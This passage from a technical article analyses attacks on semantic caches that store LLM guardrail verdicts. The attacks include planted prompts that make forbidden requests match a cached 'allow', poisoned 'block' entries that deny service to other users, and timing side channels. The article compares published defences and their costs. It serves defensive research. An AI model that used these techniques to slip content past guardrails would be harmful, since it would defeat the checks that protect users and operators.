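An attacker could instead try to make the service refuse harmless prompts. The attacker submits a forbidden prompt, which the cache correctly stores with the verdict "block". Other users whose harmless prompts match it then get the same verdict. Wu and colleagues list denial of service among the possible aims of an attack on stored responses.

This would remove the main obstacle to the newer attack in the follow-up, because the attacker would not have to persuade a language model to write a false answer. A correct verdict from the guardrail would be enough, so making the guardrail more accurate would not prevent the attack, as with the planted images in the work on perceptual hashes.

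The attack would still need a shared cache. Microsoft's sample policy gives each subscription its own part of the cache, so an entry planted under one subscription could not affect another. But one subscription may serve many people, and all the school's students would probably share the same part of the cache.

A single wrong match could also block most ways of asking the same question, if verdicts behaved like the responses in Wu and colleagues' paraphrase test. The students would notice the refusals, but an operator who looked up the stored prompt would find that its "block" was correct. To find the mistake, the operator would have to compare that prompt with the ones that matched it.

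#### What an attacker could observe

Hits in a response cache are easy to recognise because they are faster and return the same text as before. In one AWS example, a hit cut the response time from 6.51 seconds to 0.11.

A verdict cache reveals less through timing. If a guardrail takes 20 milliseconds, a hit saves at most 20 milliseconds before the main model starts writing, which is easy to miss among ordinary network delays. If a reasoning guard takes 10 seconds, the difference would be obvious. An attacker could therefore detect matches most easily with the guardrails that gain most from a cache.

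Input length may also matter. The published attacks mostly targeted short factual questions, while a guardrail may read a whole conversation or a long document. A short forbidden passage might barely change the embedding of a long text, which would make a false match more likely. But an attacker can't easily match a stored conversation without knowing roughly what it contains.

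## Ways to limit reuse and what they cost

Researchers have published several defences for semantic caches, nearly all designed for stored answers. Some work less well for verdicts, and some would take as much computing as running the guardrail again.

### A secret addition to the key

An attacker who can't see a cache's embedding model has to prepare prompts using a different one. The operator can make those prompts less accurate by adding a secret string, called a salt, to every prompt before computing its embedding. Stored and new prompts get the same salt, so they can still match.

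Zhang and colleagues tested adding a random five-token salt to the prompt. The best version lowered their attack's hit rate by 21 percentage points in GPTCache and by 11 points in a semantic KV cache, but most planted prompts still matched. Adding the salt at the end of the prompt lowered the hit rate by less than 10 points in both caches.

A secret salt helps much more when cache keys have to match exactly, as with the random number vLLM mixed into its hash. A salted embedding still has to place similar prompts close together, and an attacker can exploit that without knowing the salt.

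### Separate caches for each user

If a cache returns only entries that the same user created, nobody can plant a response for someone else. Per-user caches also prevent a privacy leak that Liang and colleagues mention, in which an attacker uses response times to learn what other people have asked.

Separate caches have a lower hit rate than a shared one. If 30 students at the language school each type "Hello world", an operator with separate caches has to run 30 full checks instead of one and store the same verdict 30 times.

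Zhang and colleagues expect fewer cache hits but give no figure. Wu and colleagues write that one person rarely sends similar queries repeatedly, but the small *MeanCache* study found that people often do.

Separate caches don't stop users from exploiting their own stored "allow" verdicts.

### Filters on unusual text

Some planted prompts contain odd strings of words. A filter can look for these by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly.

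Wu and colleagues tested a perplexity filter and two other defences against their own attack. One rewords each incoming prompt, which may break a carefully prepared match. The other uses three classifiers trained to detect malicious instructions and flags a prompt if at least two of them agree. They scored each defence by

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

where P is the share of flagged prompts that are malicious and R is the share of malicious prompts that the defence flags. A perfect defence scores 1.

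| Defence | Average F1 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0.37 | About 78% of the prompts it flagged were harmless |
| Rewording | 0.53 | Missed many malicious prompts |
| Three classifiers | 0.50 | Missed many malicious prompts |

The classifiers caught at least 95% of the prompts with an obvious malicious instruction, but they caught none of the black-box prompts in a group that read more like ordinary requests. Wu and colleagues conclude that judging each prompt alone doesn't work, because many planted prompts look harmless.

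A filter can also run when the cache stores an entry, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, to keep suspicious prompts out. But Liang and colleagues found that a perplexity filter rejecting 5% of harmless matches reduced the hit rate of Zhang and colleagues' attack only from 80% to 65%. For a version of Wu and colleagues' attack, the rate fell from 95% to 93%. In both cases the attacker had chosen wording with low perplexity.

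### Checking the stored response against the new prompt

Wu and colleagues' own defence runs after the cache has matched a new prompt to a stored one. It measures how predictable the stored response is as a reply to the new prompt. For instance, a description of Mount Fuji is an unlikely reply to a question about the world's highest mountain, so the cache would reject that match.

In a test with 100 user queries, the defence reached an F1 score of 0.87, with scores for different kinds of attack ranging from 0.80 to 0.92. Many of the queries had a single correct answer, which makes a wrong response easier to spot. Wu and colleagues warn that the check may miss manipulated answers to open-ended questions, such as a recommendation of an obscure brand when someone asks for the best virtual-reality headset.

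Liang and colleagues obtained weaker results. With the check set to reject 5% of harmless matches, four attacks still had hit rates of 41% to 72%, compared with 80% to 97% without the check.

The check makes little sense for a verdict cache, where the stored response is just "allow" or "block". A model that estimates how likely "allow" is for a new prompt is doing the guardrail's job, so the operator could run the guardrail instead.

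### LaCache: comparing the first 20 tokens

In LaCache, which Liang and colleagues published in August 2026, when a new prompt matches a stored one, the language model writes only the first 20 tokens of a new answer. The cache then uses embeddings to compare this opening with the opening of the stored answer. If the two are similar enough, the user gets the stored answer. Otherwise the model writes a full answer.

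The reasoning is that an attacker can choose the planted prompt but can't control how the model answers someone else's genuine question.

The main tests used two language models and two embedding models. Attack hit rates count only planted prompts that had already produced the attacker's intended response.

| Prompts | Hit rate without LaCache | Hit rate with LaCache |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | 79–80% | 0–1% |
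| Wu and colleagues' attack | 82–95% | 0–4% |
| Harmless paraphrases | 95–100% | 85–93% |

LaCache misses more valid hits when the model's wording varies. In the setup with a 93% hit rate for paraphrases, the rate fell to 88% when the model chose its words more randomly. It was also 88% for pairs that asked the same question with different conversational openings.

#### Where LaCache is weaker

One variant of Wu and colleagues' attack still had a hit rate of 14%. But the model produced the intended response in only 112 of 500 attempts, so the attack succeeded in about 3% of all attempts.

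LaCache is also weaker when the harmful part comes after the first 20 tokens. In the worst case, 34 of 200 attempts (17%) succeeded. In 29 of those 34, the response gave a complete, genuine answer before the harmful text, and the two often contradicted each other, so a careful reader might notice the problem.

Liang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about LaCache and tried to pass both of its checks. One attack succeeded in none of 200 attempts, and the other in 4 of 200. In the main tests, each planted prompt had about a 0.5% chance of passing, so an attacker would need roughly 125 to 164 prompts for an even chance of getting one through. An operator would notice that many attempts more easily.

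Wrong answers that resemble the right one are harder to catch. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the planted answer is "The capital of Australia is Sydney." Its similarity to the opening of the genuine answer was 0.82, above the 0.70 threshold they used for the same models, so LaCache would have accepted it.

#### Why it saves little for a guardrail

LaCache saves computing only if writing 20 tokens takes much less work than writing the full answer. An ordinary cache pays for itself when h × C > L, where h is the hit rate, C the cost of a full check and L the cost of a lookup. If verifying each hit costs V and every hit passes, the condition becomes

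h × (C − V) > L

A single-pass guardrail may produce only one token. In that case, it has to read the whole input and produce the whole verdict before the opening of the fresh verdict can be compared with the stored one. V then equals C, the left side is zero, and the cache's savings can never exceed its overhead.

LaCache helps only when outputs are considerably longer than 20 tokens. Liang and colleagues found that generating a full 32-token answer took 22.3 milliseconds of GPU time, while verifying a hit took about 19. At a hit rate of 10%, LaCache used slightly more GPU time than having no cache, and it needed a hit rate of 23.5% to break even. For a 256-token output, the break-even rate was 0.6%.

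A reasoning guard that writes about 238 tokens per verdict could therefore save computation this way. But LaCache would compare the openings of two explanations, which might begin with the same words and end in opposite verdicts. Nobody has published a test of this.

### Looking for added text in a stored prompt

In the follow-up, *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang and colleagues describe a check that doesn't run any model after a match. Planted prompts usually combine a reworded version of the target question with extra text that changes the answer. If the cache removes that extra text, the remaining words should be closer to the genuine question.

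When the cache stores a prompt, it therefore also computes embeddings for many shortened versions of it. When a new prompt q matches a stored prompt k, the cache calculates

gain = max sim(s, q) − sim(k, q)

where s stands for each shortened version in turn. A gain above a set threshold suggests that the stored prompt contains added text.

In one example, a user asks who John Adams's wife was, and the cache holds a similar question about her name. The two questions have a similarity of 0.9958. The best shortened version scores 0.9947, a negative gain, so the cache returns the stored answer. In a planted question about a man's date of death, removing a false year raises the similarity from 0.974 to 0.996, and the cache rejects the match.

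Harmless additions such as "Please tell me" can also produce a gain, so the cache checks whether the removed text appears to have influenced the stored answer, for instance because the answer repeats some of its words. This check reduced the share of valid matches containing such phrases that the method rejected from 48%–94% to 6%–13%.

The follow-up compared this method with other defences, each set to reject about 5% of valid matches.

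| Defence | Newer attack blocked | Wu and colleagues' attack blocked | Zhang and colleagues' attack blocked | Added time per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | 24% | 37% | 96% | None |
| Secret salt | 38% | 61% | 100% | None |
| Perplexity filter | 5% | 2% | 43% | 79 ms |
| LaCache | 39% | 37% | 100% | 109 ms |
| Language model as judge | 72% | 70% | 100% | 4,440 ms |
| Removing added text | 82% | 96% | 98% | 0.02 ms |

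LaCache did much worse here than in Liang and colleagues' tests on the attacks that planted wrong answers, often worded like the right ones. The judge model was the strongest alternative but took more than four seconds per hit.

Removing added text takes almost no time but needs more storage, from 11 to 104 kilobytes per entry. A cache of 10,000 entries would need up to about one gigabyte. On real chatbot prompts, the method removed 31% of all hits, although most of these were already wrong. On search queries, it removed 3.5%.

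The researchers also tested an attacker who knew the exact wording of a future question and designed prompts to escape the check. The attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 58.7% without the defence.

The method would need changes for verdicts. The words "allow" and "block" don't show which part of a prompt influenced the verdict, so the test that spares harmless phrases would no longer work. The published method also checks only the stored prompt for added text, so it would miss text added to a new, forbidden prompt to make it match a stored "allow". It is better suited to planted "block" verdicts, because the attacker's text is then in the stored prompt.

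### vCache: learned thresholds with an error limit

Schroeder and colleagues' vCache learns a separate reuse rule for each stored prompt. The operator sets a limit on errors, and the cache uses past matches to estimate how often a stored answer is right at a given similarity.

Each time a new prompt arrives, vCache either returns the stored answer or runs the model. When it runs the model, it compares the fresh answer with the stored one and uses the result to improve its estimate. Suppose the stored answer is right with probability p and vCache reuses it with probability u. To keep errors within a limit δ, it needs

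u × (1 − p) ≤ δ

With a 1% error limit, vCache can always reuse a stored answer that is right at least 99% of the time, but it can reuse one that is right 95% of the time in only one case out of five. A new entry has no past matches, so vCache runs the model until it has some evidence. It also uses a cautious estimate of how likely the stored answer is to be right, to allow for small samples.

This caution costs many hits. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* reports these hit rates for vCache:

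| Error limit | Chatbot prompts | Search queries | Classification tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.4–3.5% | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| 1% | 6.6–6.7% | 5.4% | 14.4% |
| 2% | 13.1–13.6% | 9.8% | 28.4% |

Actual errors were 37% to 64% of the limit, so vCache could have reused more answers. Surplus, the newer cache from the same paper, raised the hit rate on search queries from 5.4% to 12.3% at the 1% limit. At the 2% limit, it barely helped on chatbot prompts and did slightly worse in two of three tests.

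The error limit applies to all requests, including those the model answers afresh, so an operator could easily mistake it for a limit on errors among reused answers. With a 1% limit on chatbot prompts, errors came to about 0.5% to 0.6% of all requests. Fewer than 7% of requests hit the cache, so about 8% of the reused answers were wrong.

The limit also applies only to disagreement with the model, so a cached answer can match the model's and still be wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a study of how AI agents reuse past work, found that 62% to 92% of the hits in a vCache-style system were wrong, in line with the model's own error rate. This matters less for a verdict cache, which is meant to return the verdict the guardrail would give. Removing the cautious estimate raised the hit rate to about 85%, but accuracy fell below the model's own, and about 1% to 5% of queries received outdated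 answers.

#### Whether the limit holds against an attacker

vCache's guarantee assumes that past matches are representative of future ones. An attacker can choose prompts for which this is false.

Suppose the school's cache has learned that 99.9% of prompts at a certain similarity to "How do you say hello in Spanish?" should get the same "allow" verdict. With a 1% limit on errors, it can reuse that verdict every time. A forbidden prompt written to reach the same similarity then gets through. If one request in 1,000 is such an attack and all of them succeed, the overall error rate is only 0.1%, which is still within the limit.

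Liang and colleagues' guarantee for LaCache covers deliberate attacks because it doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses a prompt. It requires that the planted answer differ clearly from the genuine one and that the difference appear in the opening tokens. The false answer about Australia's capital doesn't meet that requirement.

### Krites: a delayed check by a judge model

Krites, which Apple researchers describe in *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures*, does the checking after the user has an answer. It starts with a fixed collection of prompts and their reviewed answers. If a new prompt is close enough to one in the collection, the user gets that prompt's reviewed answer immediately.

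Suppose the collection has a reviewed answer to "Can my dog have honey?" and a user writes "What's the word on my dog having honey?" If the similarity is just below the threshold, the system handles the request as usual, while a judge model checks in the background whether the reviewed answer would also suit the new wording. If so, the system stores the answer under that wording for the next person who uses it.

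In simulations with a perfect judge, this more than doubled the share of chatbot requests that received a reviewed answer, without changing the total hit rate. A real judge, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed with human reviewers on 99 of 100 pairs.

A wrong approval doesn't affect the user whose prompt triggered the check, but it can affect everyone who matches the entry later. If the judge wrongly approves a share ε of pairs and approved entries answer a share a of requests, the paper limits the added error to

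ε × a

In the chatbot simulation, approved entries answered about 11% of requests. If 1% of approvals were wrong, the wrong ones would add errors to at most about 0.1% of requests. Running the judge takes extra computation, which is worthwhile only if people use the newly approved wording again.

A verdict cache has less to gain from Krites, because the guardrail judges the new prompt after a miss anyway, and the cache can store that verdict without calling another model. Krites would help mainly if people had reviewed the stored verdicts and the operator trusted them more than the guardrail's. It also doesn't check matches above the threshold, so it can't catch a successful forced match, which is always above it.

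### Expiry times

An expiry time limits how long a cache keeps a wrong verdict. Wu and colleagues report that Alibaba's cache removes an entry after 10 seconds by default, no matter how often it is used.

The cost depends on how often the same prompt comes back. If a prompt arrives r times per second on average and its entry lasts T seconds, each full check leads to about r × T hits before the entry expires. The hit rate for that prompt is therefore

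r × T / (1 + r × T)

| How often the prompt arrives | Expiry after 10 seconds | Expiry after 5 minutes | Expiry after 23 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a second | 91% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| Once a minute | 14% | 83% | 99.9% |
| Once an hour | 0.3% | 8% | 96% |

A short expiry time keeps most of the hits on very common prompts but loses nearly all the hits on rare ones.

Expiry works well against stale verdicts. If cache entries last five minutes and an operator replaces the guardrail model, all the old model's verdicts are gone five minutes later, even without a restart.

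Expiry does less against an attacker, who can plant an entry again after it expires. Wu and colleagues point out that even occasional success can be enough to spread false information. Someone who wants a forbidden prompt to match a stored "allow" can create that entry by sending a harmless prompt first, and needs it for only a moment.

In version 4 of Google Safe Browsing, which web browsers use to look up dangerous addresses, the server sends one cache duration with each dangerous address it reports and a separate one for lookups that find no match. A guardrail operator could have similar reasons to cache "allow" and "block" verdicts for different lengths of time, since wrongly allowing a request and wrongly blocking one have different consequences.

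### Reusing only one kind of verdict

Some systems, such as the email system in *Half-Moon Cookie* and the prompt scanners Rebuff and Vigil, use similarity only to block inputs, never to allow them.

If a cache reuses only "block" verdicts, an attacker can't get a forbidden prompt through by forcing a match with a cached prompt. The attacker could still plant a "block" verdict that makes the service refuse other people's harmless prompts.

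Reusing only "block" verdicts removes most of the savings, because every prompt that doesn't match a stored "block" still needs a full check. If a guardrail blocks 2% of prompts, the cache can avoid at most 2% of checks. A similarity search that takes 2 milliseconds needs a hit rate of about 3% to save time with a 68-millisecond guard, so at 2% it would slow the service down. With a ten-second reasoning guard, it could still save a little time.

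Reusing only "allow" verdicts has the opposite effect. With the same guardrail, 98% of prompts could still benefit from the cache, and no harmless prompt would be blocked because of a verdict stored for someone else's prompt. But a forced match could let forbidden content through, which is usually the more serious error. *Smart Whitelisting Using Locality Sensitive Hashing* describes a method with the same risk for files.
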